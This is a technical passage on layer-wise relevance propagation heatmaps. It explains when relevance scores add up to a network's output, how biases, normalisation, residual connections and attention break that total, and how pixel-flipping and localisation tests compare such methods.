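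In the heatmaps for boats, the Fisher model's relevance is mostly on the water below the boat. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect this model to do much worse on boats out of the water, although its precision on the test photographs was only six points below the network's.

Their best-known finding concerns horse photographs, on which the two models were almost equally precise. In one photograph, nearly all of the Fisher model's relevance fell in the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the Fisher model's heatmap changed completely, while the network's hardly changed. An average heatmap over many horse photographs also showed relevance concentrated in that corner.

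The outside-inside ratio alone would not have revealed this. The Fisher model's ratio for horses is 0.40, slightly below its average for all classes. Perhaps many horse photographs had no tag, but the ratio also lumps together all relevance outside the object, whether it falls on a copyright tag or a meadow. A low ratio doesn't show that the model recognises the object properly. The Fisher model's ratio for sheep is only 0.25, but its heatmaps suggest that it responds to the texture of wool and ignores the animal's shape.

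Most of the relevance can lie outside the box even when the ratio is low, because the ratio compares average relevance per pixel, not shares of the total. Suppose the box covers 20% of an image and the ratio is 0.28. The outside then has 0.28 · 0.8 = 0.224 units of relevance for every 0.2 units inside, or 53% of the total.

Several features of the method affect the numbers:

- A box around a slanted aeroplane contains a lot of sky, which counts as "inside". When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the measurement on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the ratios were higher. They attribute this to boxes that covered less of the object. The deeper GoogleNet had lower ratios there than CaffeNet.
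- The Fisher model's pixel scores come from dividing patch scores equally, which moves some relevance across the edge of the object. The network's scores don't have this problem, so part of the difference between the models may come from the method of explanation.
- Lapuschkin and colleagues computed scores with the ε rule, using stabilising constants of 1 and 100, and for the network also with the αβ rule. The constant absorbs some of the relevance, and Bach and colleagues point out that it absorbs all of it if it becomes very large, so the region totals need not sum to the output. If every region lost the same fraction of its relevance, the ratio would stay the same, but nothing guarantees this.

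### Heads, bodies and hidden neurons

Gibaru and Nyiri used more precise regions in their study of VGG-16. They took photographs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, which marks the outline of each animal and puts a box around its head. They defined the head as the animal's pixels inside a slightly enlarged box, the body as its other pixels, and the background as everything else. They examined 581 photographs and kept 200, of 63 cats and 137 dogs. They rejected the others mostly because cropping had cut off part of the head, or the head or body was too small.

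Under the z+ rule, the median results were:

| Region | Share of the image's area | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 21% | 42% |
| Body | 26% | 22% |
| Background | 49% | 18% |
| Constant terms | – | 17% |

Per pixel, the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance as the body, and it received more than the body in 198 of the 200 photographs. Splitting the output equally among the pixels would give a factor of 1. With Gibaru and Nyiri's activity-dependent version of the αβ rule, the factor was 2.1.

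Gibaru and Nyiri also wanted to know which hidden neurons passed relevance to the head. They set every pixel in the head to 1 and every other pixel to 0, then ran these numbers forward through the network. Each neuron averages the numbers it receives, weighted by the proportions in which it would divide its relevance among its inputs. The result is the fraction of the neuron's relevance that ends up in the head, and one forward pass per region gives this fraction for every neuron. Multiplying the fraction by the neuron's relevance gives the amount it sends to the head. Adding these amounts over all neurons in a convolutional layer gives the region total for the head.

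The small network shows the accounting. Under the z+ rule, h₁ has a relevance of 4 and sends half of it to pixel 1. If the region is pixel 1 alone, the number that reaches h₁ is therefore 1/2, and 1/2 · 4 = 2, which is pixel 1's score. Since h₂ has no relevance under this rule, LRP-0 gives a more interesting table:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Relevance of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
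| Through h₁ | 4 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Through h₂ | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Score of the pixel | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4 |

A row shows where in the image a neuron's relevance ends up, and a column shows which neurons a pixel's score comes through. Pixels 1 and 2 together get 8 through h₁ and −1 through h₂. The table still adds up with signed scores, but its entries are no longer fractions of a whole, since 8 is more than h₁'s total relevance of 6. For this reason, Gibaru and Nyiri applied the method only to rules without negative scores.

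In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, 24 of the 512 channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions) carried half of the head's relevance. The ten channels most important for the head got 76% of their relevance from the head. In the median photograph, only three of these were also among the ten most important for the body. The network therefore seems to process heads and bodies through largely different channels.

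This doesn't show that the head decides which breed the network names. In a separate test on 50 photographs of other subjects, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the z+ rule ranked the pixels almost identically for the network's first- and second-choice classes. If this also holds for pets, the head would look just as important for the second-choice breed. Gibaru and Nyiri also state that the shares describe the flow under a chosen rule and do not causally test the hidden neurons.

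### A region's total and the effect of removing it

It is tempting to read a region total of 7 as "without this region, the output would be 7 lower". We can test this in the small network by setting pixels of the image (1, 2, 1) to zero:

| Pixels set to zero | Region total (LRP-0) | New output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 7 | −3 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | −1 | 5 |
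| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Each pixel's score equals the drop in output when we remove that pixel alone. But removing pixels 1 and 2 together lowers the output by only 5, from 4 to −1, although their scores sum to 7.

The missing 2 comes from pixel 3. In the full image, pixel 3 lowers h₁ by 1, which lowers the output by 2. This happens only while pixels 1 and 2 keep h₁ active. Without them, the weighted sum in h₁ is −1 and the ReLU turns it into 0, so pixel 3 no longer lowers h₁. Removing the region therefore takes away its own contribution and also cancels 2 of the 3 points that pixel 3 was subtracting.

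We can measure this interaction by comparing four outputs:

I = f(x) − f(without 1) − f(without 2) + f(without both) = 4 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 2

The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects minus the interaction, 5 + 2 − 2 = 5. For pixels 1 and 3, the interaction is zero, so the region total is correct.

The total of 7 does equal the rise in output when we start with a black image and switch on pixels 1 and 2. The region's effect is 7 without pixel 3 and 5 with it, so a single total can't give the effect in both cases.

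No set of scores can match every row of the table. To predict the effects of removing single pixels, the scores must be 5, 2 and −3, but the first two sum to 7, which is not the effect of removing both pixels. Ancona and colleagues use the name Sensitivity-n for the requirement that the scores of any n features sum to the effect of removing them together. For this image, LRP-0 meets it for n = 1 and n = 3 but not for n = 2. Completeness is the case where n is the total number of features.

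A region's total can also be right when the single scores are wrong. In the earlier two-pixel saturation example, DeepLIFT gave each pixel 1/2. The total of 1 correctly predicts the effect of removing both pixels, but the score of 1/2 doesn't predict the effect of removing just one. Something similar could happen with a photograph of a dog if the network could recognise it from either the head or the body alone. Both regions would have a positive total, but covering only one might change the output very little.

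In large networks, the size of the region matters too. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and recorded how the output changed. The resulting maps focused on the main subject only when the squares were large.

### Cancellation and the choice of rule

A region total near zero can mean that nothing in the region matters, or that large positive and negative scores have cancelled. For the image (0, 3, 1), the LRP-0 scores are 0, 3 and −3. The scores of pixels 2 and 3 add up to zero, the same as the score of the black pixel 1. But removing pixel 3 alone would raise the output from 0 to 3.

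Positive and negative scores can cancel when added, which can affect measurements of context. In one photograph, Lapuschkin and colleagues' Fisher model assigned positive relevance to the grass around a sheep and negative relevance to a human face. Both are context, but their scores partly cancel in a signed sum, so the model appears to use less context than it does. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe their ratio as a measure of positive relevance, but their formula doesn't exclude negative scores. Gibaru and Nyiri found that LRP-0 scores in VGG-16 alternate in sign from pixel to pixel and largely cancel within patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

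One solution is to report the positive and negative totals of each region separately. Both still add up across regions, and together they still sum to the output. However, their sizes depend heavily on the rule. In the small network, with the image (1, 2, 1), the totals are:

| Method | Pixels 1 and 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixels 1 and 2 as a percentage of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| z+ | 4 | 0 | 100% |
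| Shapley values | 6⅙ | −2⅙ | 154% |
| LRP-0 | 7 | −3 | 175% |
| αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | 14⅔ | −10⅔ | 367% |

For Shapley values, a region's total also depends on whether we group its pixels before computing the values or add the pixels' separate values afterwards. If we treat pixels 1 and 2 as one unit that we switch on or off together, its Shapley value is the average of 7 and 5, which is 6. Adding the separate values of the two pixels gives 6⅙.

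A claim that the head "carries 42% of the output" is incomplete without the rule used to compute the scores. Under a rule that allows negative scores, the same region's scores could add up to more than 100% of the output, so the percentage would no longer be a share in the ordinary sense.

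## Where is the total lost in real networks, and can it be restored?

When Gibaru and Nyiri divided VGG-16's output between heads, bodies and backgrounds, about 17% of it went to constant terms inside the network rather than to pixels. The small network does not have this problem because its neurons have no constant terms. Most real networks have them, along with other components that break the sum in less obvious ways.

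### Constant terms

The usual name for a neuron's constant is its bias. Before its ReLU, a neuron j with bias b_j computes

z_j = Σ_i a_i·w_ij + b_j.

LRP-0 divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to the terms of this sum, and the bias is one of them. It therefore receives

(b_j / z_j) · R_j.

No pixel feeds the bias, so this relevance goes no further.

Suppose we add a bias of 1 to h₁. For the image (1, 2, 1), h₁ rises from 3 to 4 and the output from 4 to 6. In the decomposition, h₁ now receives 8 and h₂ receives −2. The 8 is split among the three pixels and the bias in the proportions 2 : 2 : −1 : 1, so the bias receives a quarter of it, which is 2. The pixel scores are still 5, 2 and −3, which sum to 4, or 2 less than the output.

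The bias share can also be negative. With a bias of −1 instead, the output is 2. The bias gets −2 and the pixels again get 4, which is 200% of the output.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give the exact accounting for a whole ReLU network:

f(x) = Σ_p x_p · ∂f/∂x_p + Σ_j b_j · ∂f/∂b_j

The proof treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. This enlarged network has no constants, so its Gradient×Input scores add up to its output, and the scores of the extra inputs are the bias terms. In the example with a bias of 1, the derivative with respect to the bias is 2, so the bias term is 2, and the scores of the original inputs sum to 4.

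Batch normalisation adds biases that are easy to overlook. During training, the layer standardises each neuron's weighted sum z using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of images. Afterwards it uses a fixed mean m and standard deviation s from training, and outputs g·(z − m)/s + c, where g and c are learned numbers. This is a multiple of z plus the constant c − g·m/s, which acts as a bias. If m is 1 for h₁ and the layer changes nothing else, it has the same effect as a bias of −1. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

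Curved activation functions have implicit biases too. If a neuron applies a function g to its weighted sum z, Gradient×Input accounts for g′(z)·z and leaves out the implicit bias, g(z) − g′(z)·z. This remainder is zero for the ReLU. Many transformers use the GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, which outputs 0.84 at z = 1. Its slope times its input is 1.08 at that point, so the implicit bias is −0.24.

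### What to do with the bias share

One can report the bias share separately or spread it over the neuron's inputs. With a bias of 1 in h₁, this gives:

| Treatment of the bias share | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report separately | 5 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Spread equally | 5⅔ | 2⅔ | −2⅓ | – |
| Spread in proportion to contributions | 6⅓ | 3⅓ | −3⅔ | – |

Each row sums to 6, but the pixel scores mean different things. In the top row, each score still equals the drop in output when we black out that pixel alone, but this is no longer true after spreading. With separate reporting, the heatmap accounts for only 4 of the 6, so its caption should state the other 2.

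Subtracting the separate bias share is not the same as comparing the image with a black baseline, because the bias share can differ from the network's output for a black image. Both are 2 here, but with a bias of −1, a black image leaves h₁ inactive and the output is 0, while the bias share for (1, 2, 1) is −2.

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) uses equal spreading for part of a translation model. It approximates the model's softmax functions by a first-order Taylor expansion and divides the constant term equally among the n inputs. The drawback of equal spreading is that even an input with a weight of zero would get a share of the relevance just for being connected, which violates the null feature axiom.

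Proportional spreading leaves the bias out of the denominator, so the inputs share all the relevance. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) does this implicitly by passing relevance through batch normalisation unchanged. Proportional spreading makes some sense for a negative bias, which acts as a threshold the inputs must overcome. With a bias of −1 in h₁, it gives 3⅔, ⅔ and −2⅓, the same scores as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a black baseline. It makes less sense for a positive bias, because it credits the pixels with activity that would be there without them.

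Dividing all of a neuron's relevance among its inputs, with no share for the bias, can also be unstable. If a neuron has contributions of 2 and −1.99 and a bias of 1, its value is 1.01. Dividing a relevance of 1.01 between the two inputs in proportion to their contributions gives them about 202 and −201, because the contributions sum to only 0.01.

Full-gradients give each bias term its own score. In a convolutional layer, every neuron has a position in the image, so the layer's bias scores form a map. Each score belongs to a neuron that responds to a whole patch rather than a single pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret see this as an advantage, because a bicycle wheel can matter to a network even if no single pixel of it does. In the earlier saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, full-gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the outer constant. The method needs no baseline, but it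 still gives the pixel a score of zero.

Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad method makes one heatmap by taking absolute values, rescaling each map to between 0 and 1, enlarging it to the size of the image and adding the maps together. It leaves out the biases of fully connected layers because they have no position in the image. The complete set of full-gradients sums to the output, but the FullGrad heatmap does not, and its scores have no sign. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the heatmap is an approximation, and they recommend choosing the processing steps to suit the application and the planned evaluation.

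### Stabilisers and one-sided neurons

The stabilising constant ε in the ε rule absorbs relevance in a similar way. A neuron with value z_k keeps back the fraction

ε / (|z_k| + ε).

In the original small network, whose output is 4, the pixel scores sum to 3.98 when ε is 0.01. When ε is 1, the scores are about 2.93, 1.33 and −1.73, which sum to 2.53. Multiplying them by 4/2.53 would restore the total but not the LRP-0 map, because weakly active neurons lose a larger fraction of their relevance than strongly active ones. The ratio of pixel 1's score to pixel 2's falls from 2.5 to 2.2.

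This loss gives no information about the network, because whoever draws the heatmap chooses ε. Gibaru and Nyiri designed their earlier Relative LRP to avoid small denominators without such a constant, but it conserves the total only up to a multiplicative factor.

The αβ rule can triple the total at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign, as we saw, and it can also reverse the total's sign. For the image (0, 1, 2), h₁ is 0, h₂ is 3 and the output is −3, so the output neuron has only a negative contribution. With α = 2 and β = 1, it sends −1 · (−3) = 3 to h₂. Because h₂ has only positive contributions, it doubles this and gives the pixels 0, 2 and 4. The scores sum to 6, and pixels that lowered the output look like evidence for the class. Under the z+ rule, nothing reaches the pixels because the output neuron has no positive contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri's correction, which divides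 the relevance once among whatever contributions exist, gives the pixels 0, −1 and −2.

Stabilisers can hide this error. *Playing the Network Backward* describes a common implementation that adds each bias to the positive or negative contributions, depending on its sign, and adds ε to both denominators. If one group is empty, the code computes 0/ε = 0 instead of failing on 0/0, so the user gets no warning that the total is wrong.

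The z+ rule can also lose part of the output for reasons other than one-sided neurons. Gibaru and Nyiri found that it did so on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative. Their version of the αβ rule, with weights that vary between neurons, conserved the total.

### Residual connections

Many image networks, including the widely used ResNet family, add a block's input to its output. The sum is y = s + m, where s comes through the shortcut and m through the block. Any split of y's relevance between s and m conserves the total, so the difficulty is choosing which split to use.

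LRP-0 divides the relevance between the shortcut and the block in proportion to their outputs, s and m. If s is 100 and m is −99, their sum y is 1, and a relevance of 1 is split into 100 for the shortcut and −99 for the block. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) reports numerical instabilities of this kind in transformers and adds a normalisation step to control them.

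Otsuki and colleagues consider two alternatives for ResNet. One gives each path half the relevance. The other, which they adopt after preliminary experiments, divides it in proportion to absolute values:

R_s = |s| / (|s| + |m|) · R_y and R_m = |m| / (|s| + |m|) · R_y

In the example, the paths get relevance of about 0.503 and 0.497. These values are stable and sum to 1, but the block now gets positive relevance even though it lowered y by 99. Bach and colleagues warned about this flaw in the absolute rule.

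Otsuki and colleagues also found that their maps tended to concentrate too much on irrelevant regions, so they round the scores to a small number of levels before display. Rounding doesn't preserve the sum, so their proof of conservation applies only to the unrounded scores.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers usually contain layer normalisation, which standardises the values in a layer separately for each input. For values a₁, …, a_n with mean m and variance v, its core is

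y_i = (a_i − m) / √(v + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In batch normalisation, the mean and variance are fixed after training. Here they depend on the image, and this has a drastic effect on Gradient×Input.

Ignore ε for a moment and multiply all the values by a positive number t. Both a_i − m and √v grow by the factor t, so y_i stays the same. If we differentiate y_j(t·a) = y_j(a) with respect to t and set t = 1, we get

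Σ_i a_i · ∂y_j/∂a_i = 0 for every j.

By the chain rule, the total relevance below the layer is then

Σ_i a_i · ∂f/∂a_i = Σ_j ∂f/∂y_j · Σ_i a_i · ∂y_j/∂a_i = 0.

The individual scores can be nonzero, but they add up to zero however large the output is. In the network without constants, doubling the input doubled the output, so by the same argument the scores added up to f(x).

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) includes ε and shows that the layer passes on the fraction ε/(v + ε) of the total, where v is the variance. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, that is about one part in 100,000.

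Their repair is to treat the factor 1/√(v + ε) as a constant when computing the explanation. The remaining operation, subtracting the mean, is linear and conserves relevance. In code, this means marking the factor as a constant and running Gradient×Input as usual.

We can try this in the small network by normalising h₁ and h₂ to y₁ and y₂ before the last layer, so that f = 2y₁ − y₂. For the image (1, 2, 1), the hidden values 3 and 2 have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they become 1 and −1, and the output is 3. Two unequal values always become 1 and −1, so small changes to the image don't change the output, and Gradient×Input gives (0, 0, 0). Normalisation divides by the standard deviation, and if we fix that factor at 1/0.5 = 2, the output becomes 3h₁ − 3h₂, which is 9x₁ − 6x₃ near this image. The scores are then 9, 0 and −6, which sum to the output of 3.

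The total is correct again, but the scores now describe a network whose scale is fixed. Pixel 3 has a score of −6, yet blacking it out leaves the real network's output at 3.

### Attention

An attention layer lets each patch of an image collect information from the others. Leaving out a further linear step, the output for patch j is a weighted average of the patches' vectors x_i:

y_j = Σ_i p_ij · x_i, with p_ij = e^(q_ij) / Σ_k e^(q_kj)

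The matching score q_ij is a product of the vectors of patches i and j, with learned weights. The image therefore affects y_j through both the vectors and the attention weights p_ij.

Scaling shows what this does to the sum. If we multiply all the vectors by t, the matching scores grow by t². Differentiating the output with respect to t at t = 1 gives

y_j + 2 · Cov_j(q, x),

where Cov_j is the covariance between matching scores and vectors under the attention weights of patch j. Conservation would require y_j alone. Ali and colleagues derive the corresponding error in the relevance total. They point out that it is likely to be nonzero, since the matching scores are themselves functions of the vectors.

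For example, if two patches hold one number each, 1 and 0, and each patch's matching score is its number times the first patch's number, the scores are 1 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.73 and 0.27, and the output for the first patch is 0.73. Gradient×Input assigns the patches a total of 1.12.

Ali and colleagues again hold constant the quantity that causes the problem, in this case the attention weights. The layer is then a weighted sum, and the first patch gets 0.73. This leaves out any influence a patch has on where the network attends, so a patch that contributes only by directing attention to another gets no credit for doing so.

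Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the output for two transformers, one that classifies movie reviews and one that classifies handwritten digits. On the digits, the Gradient×Input totals were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. With both repairs, the totals were much closer to the outputs but still not equal. They think biases probably caused the remaining gap. Activation functions may have contributed too. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early implementations, including the one by Ali and colleagues, had no LRP rule for the activation functions between attention layers. The paper's own method passes relevance through these functions unchanged, which avoids their implicit biases.

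Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, chose to let relevance flow through the attention weights as well. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* contrasts this with the fixed-weight rule, which the 2025 paper calls CP-LRP. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product p_ij·x_i equally between its two factors. This conserves the total, whereas Gradient×Input would give the full amount to each factor and so double it. The next step is the softmax that produced the attention weights. If R_i is the relevance of weight p_i, the matching score q_i gets

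q_i · (R_i − p_i · Σ_k R_k).

This is Gradient×Input applied to the softmax, and it generally doesn't conserve the total. Suppose the larger attention weight in the example above has a relevance of 1 and the other has a relevance of 0. The matching scores then have relevances of 1 · (1 − 0.73) = 0.27 and 0. The missing 0.73 is the constant term of a Taylor expansion, the same kind of term that the translation paper divides equally among the inputs.

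AttnLRP can assign a patch relevance for its effect on the attention weights, but the scores may then no longer add up to the network's output. Treating those weights as constants conserves the total at this step, but the explanation doesn't show how the patches influenced them.

### Positional embeddings

A transformer has no built-in way to tell where a patch was in the image. Many vision transformers therefore add a learned vector for each position, called a positional embedding, to the vector that describes the patch's content. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods for transformers lose part of the total here because they keep only the content's share. If a patch has content e and positional embedding p, they use the ε rule to give the position

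R_p = p / (e + p + ε) · R_(e+p),

applied to each component of the vectors. In three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, the positional part made up 16.75% of the relevance in the smallest model, 22.39% in the middle one and 9.22% in the largest.

A positional embedding of this kind is the same for every image, so mathematically it is another bias. Bakish and colleagues add its relevance to the score of the patch at that position, so the score measures both the patch's content and the presence of a patch there. They also add up only the positive parts of the relevance in their final maps, so the maps don't sum to the output even though the splitting rule conserves the total.

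They give an example in which the weights on the content of the tokens (the text equivalent of patches) are all zero, so the output depends only on positions and a bias. Existing rules assign zero to every token, which they call unfaithful. But zero seems to be the right score for the content, and the null feature axiom requires it. The existing rules lack a separate entry for position.

Some transformers instead encode position by rotating the vectors that determine the matching scores. Bakish and colleagues build on AttnLRP to trace relevance back to these rotations. No relevance would reach the rotations if the attention weights were treated as fixed.

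### How much survives in vision transformers

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of attention rule affects the total. They compared rules on 200 images, using publicly available pretrained models without further training. They divided the sum of the relevance scores by the logit, so a ratio of 1 means exact conservation. The ratio was 0.82 with fixed attention weights and 0.29 with AttnLRP's Taylor rule for the softmax.

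The measure is a signed sum, so positive and negative errors can offset each other. A ratio of 0.29 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 71% of the relevance disappeared at one step, and errors could also cancel and leave a ratio near 1.

On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the Taylor rule located objects better, although its conservation error was more than twice as large. In the paper's main benchmark, the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 78% of images for AttnLRP and 70% for HiLRP, which uses fixed attention. On the similar DeiT-B, the figures were 84% for AttnLRP and 90% for HiLRP. The benchmark compares complete methods, so the attention rule may not explain the whole difference. *Playing the Network Backward* also found an advantage for fixed attention on ViT-B/16, where the localisation score was 0.711 with fixed weights and 0.624 with ordinary gradients through the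 attention block.

Nishankar and colleagues designed HiLRP for transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to parts of the image. They reduce these networks to four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two image-dependent quantities, normalisations, and rearrangements of values. If the rule for each operation conserves relevance, so does any network built from them. They compared the result with a simple extension of AttnLRP that falls back on gradients where it has no rule. The table shows the sum of the pixel scores as a fraction of the logit, for 100 images:

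| Network | Extended AttnLRP | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The scaling argument predicts these zeros for a normalisation layer that has no rule of its own. Nishankar and colleagues warn that a layer can be left without a rule by accident, because some software defines variants of these layers that a general repair misses. Their code therefore stops if any normalisation runs without its rule. Adding up the scores is a useful check because it can reveal a fault that the position of the highest-scoring pixel does not. In the four networks with a total of zero, that pixel still lay on the object in 80% to 93% of images.

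HiLRP's pixel scores sum to 13% of the logit, so they don't satisfy conservation in the usual sense, although Nishankar and colleagues call the method "conservation-valid". They prove conservation for the steps between patches, apart from biases and stabilisers, and acknowledge that it is only approximate at the pixels. They attribute the loss to the γ rule in the first layers, but they also show that this rule loses relevance only to biases and the stabiliser, so these are the likelier causes.

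HiLRP also did poorly on MobileViT-v2, where one normalisation subtracts an average over the whole image, so every position depends on every other. Nishankar and colleagues tried treating this average as a constant, but dropped the idea because it made localisation worse and didn't improve conservation.

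## Do maps that add up perform better in tests?

A heatmap can do well by one measure even when its scores are far from adding up to the network's output. In four of the networks that Nishankar and colleagues examined, one method's pixel scores summed to zero, yet its highest-scoring pixel usually lay on the object. Researchers mostly test heatmaps in one of three ways. They alter the highest-scoring pixels and record how far the output falls, compare the heatmap with the object's outline, or randomise the network's weights and check whether the heatmap changes.

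### Pixel flipping

If high scores mark the pixels that matter to the network, altering those pixels should make the output fall quickly. Bach and colleagues tried this on images whose pixels were either on or off, flipping one pixel at a time. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They overwrite small squares of the image in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and calculate

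AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x) − f(x_k)],

where x_k is the image after k squares and k runs from 0 to L. They then average this over many images. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher value is better.

In the small network, we can black out the pixels of the image (1, 2, 1) one at a time:

| Map | Scores | Order | Outputs | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5, 2, −3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, −1, −1, 0 | 3.5 |
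| Sensitivity map | 25, 1, 9 | 1, 3, 2 | 4, −1, 2, 0 | 2.75 |
| Sensitivity map times 4/35 | 2.86, 0.11, 1.03 | 1, 3, 2 | 4, −1, 2, 0 | 2.75 |
| Arbitrary scores | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, −1, −1, 0 | 3.5 |

The sensitivity map does worse because it ranks pixel 3 second, and blacking out pixel 3 raises the output. Multiplying the map by 4/35 makes it conservative but leaves the order unchanged, so the AOPC stays the same. The arbitrary scores do as well as LRP-0 even though they sum to 6 instead of 4. We can use pixel flipping to check whether one ranking of the pixels is better than another, but not whether the scores have the right total.

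The result also depends on what replaces the pixels. If we turn them white (a brightness of 3) in LRP-0's order, the output goes from 4 to 14, 15 and 9, and the AOPC is −6.5. With photographs, an image full of random squares looks like nothing in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange and not because the network has lost its evidence. Blurring the squares preserves their colours and does less damage, but the altered images are still unnatural. To avoid this problem, a test called ROAR retrains the network on altered images, which takes a lot of computation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out in *When Explanations Lie* that Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse on ROAR than a random ranking.

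### LRP, sensitivity maps and deconvolution

Samek and colleagues used pixel flipping to compare LRP with sensitivity maps and deconvolution. They took 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets, ILSVRC2012 (objects), SUN397 (scenes) and MIT Places (scenes). One existing network classified the objects, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. In each photograph, they overwrote 100 squares of 9 × 9 pixels, 15.7% of the image, with random values. They repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

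LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest this is because the network was not trained on SUN397, so its derivatives there are unreliable. On MIT Places, the same network's sensitivity maps were clearly better than random, at least for the first squares.

LRP heatmaps were also the least complex, measured by file size. Saved as PNG images, they averaged 154 to 155 kilobytes, compared with 164 to 167 for deconvolution and 177 to 183 for sensitivity maps. A smaller file suggests less noise but not necessarily a better explanation, since a blank image would be even smaller.

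This design doesn't isolate the effect of conservation. For sensitivity maps and deconvolution, Samek and colleagues combined a pixel's three colour values by taking a norm, which discards their signs, while for LRP they added the signed values. LRP also uses the neurons' activity in every layer, and deconvolution drops negative signals. Each of these differences can change the order of the squares, which is all the test uses. Samek and colleagues stress that region perturbation is independent of conservation, to show that the test isn't biased towards LRP. By the same reasoning, LRP's higher AOPC is not evidence for conservation. The ε rule, which gives up part of the total for stability, did slightly better than the αβ rule, although they expected the two to perform similarly with better settings.

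A later comparison included more methods that are meant to add up. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested three image networks on 1,000 photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring squares in each photo with a blurred copy. Several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation also did much better than those three, even though its values don't sum to any particular number and Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness.

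### Agreement with object outlines

Localisation tests need photographs in which someone has outlined the object. One measure is the share of relevance that falls inside the outline. Another, called the pointing game, is whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

Both tests are weak because a network may rely on something other than the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues' Fisher model recognised a horse photograph by its copyright tag, so an accurate heatmap would have failed the test. In Samek and colleagues' example, the missing strokes on the left of a handwritten 3 distinguish it from an 8, but they lie outside the digit. A heatmap that copied the object's outline would also pass perfectly without anyone running the network.

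*Playing the Network Backward* ran several tests on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It used 565 photographs for localisation and pixel flipping, and 200 of those for stability. The table shows some of the results. The sharpened αβ rule sends more relevance along the strongest routes through the network. AttnLRP is the transformer method that lets relevance flow through the attention weights.

| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Instability under small changes to the image (lower is better) |
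|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| αβ rule | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Sharpened αβ rule | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

No method is best in all three columns. Sharpening the αβ rule improved its localisation but made pixel flipping and stability worse. *Playing the Network Backward* warns that sharper routing can remove evidence that the network uses but that lies outside the outline.

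KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for patches of pixels, did best in the pointing game, with 96%. All the pixels in a patch get the same score, so KernelSHAP scored a hit if any pixel in its top patch fell on the object. When the experimenters drew a single pixel from that patch instead, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

### Six rules with the same total

Gibaru and Nyiri compared six rules on VGG-16. For each rule, the pixel scores and bias shares added up to the output to within about one part in a million, so differences in the total can't explain differences in performance.

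They blurred squares of 16 × 16 pixels in 200 photographs, first from the highest score to the lowest and then in the opposite order. Their measure, ABPC, is the area between the two output curves, and higher is better. For localisation, they calculated the share of absolute relevance that fell on the animal in 200 pet photographs. On another 50 photographs, they compared the heatmaps for the network's first- and second-choice classes by rank correlation, where 1 means that both maps rank the pixels in the same order by absolute score.

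| Rule | Bias share | ABPC | Relevance on the animal | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| z+ | 16% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| αβ (α = 2, β = 1), corrected for one-sided neurons | 32% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| αβ with activity-dependent weights | 10% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
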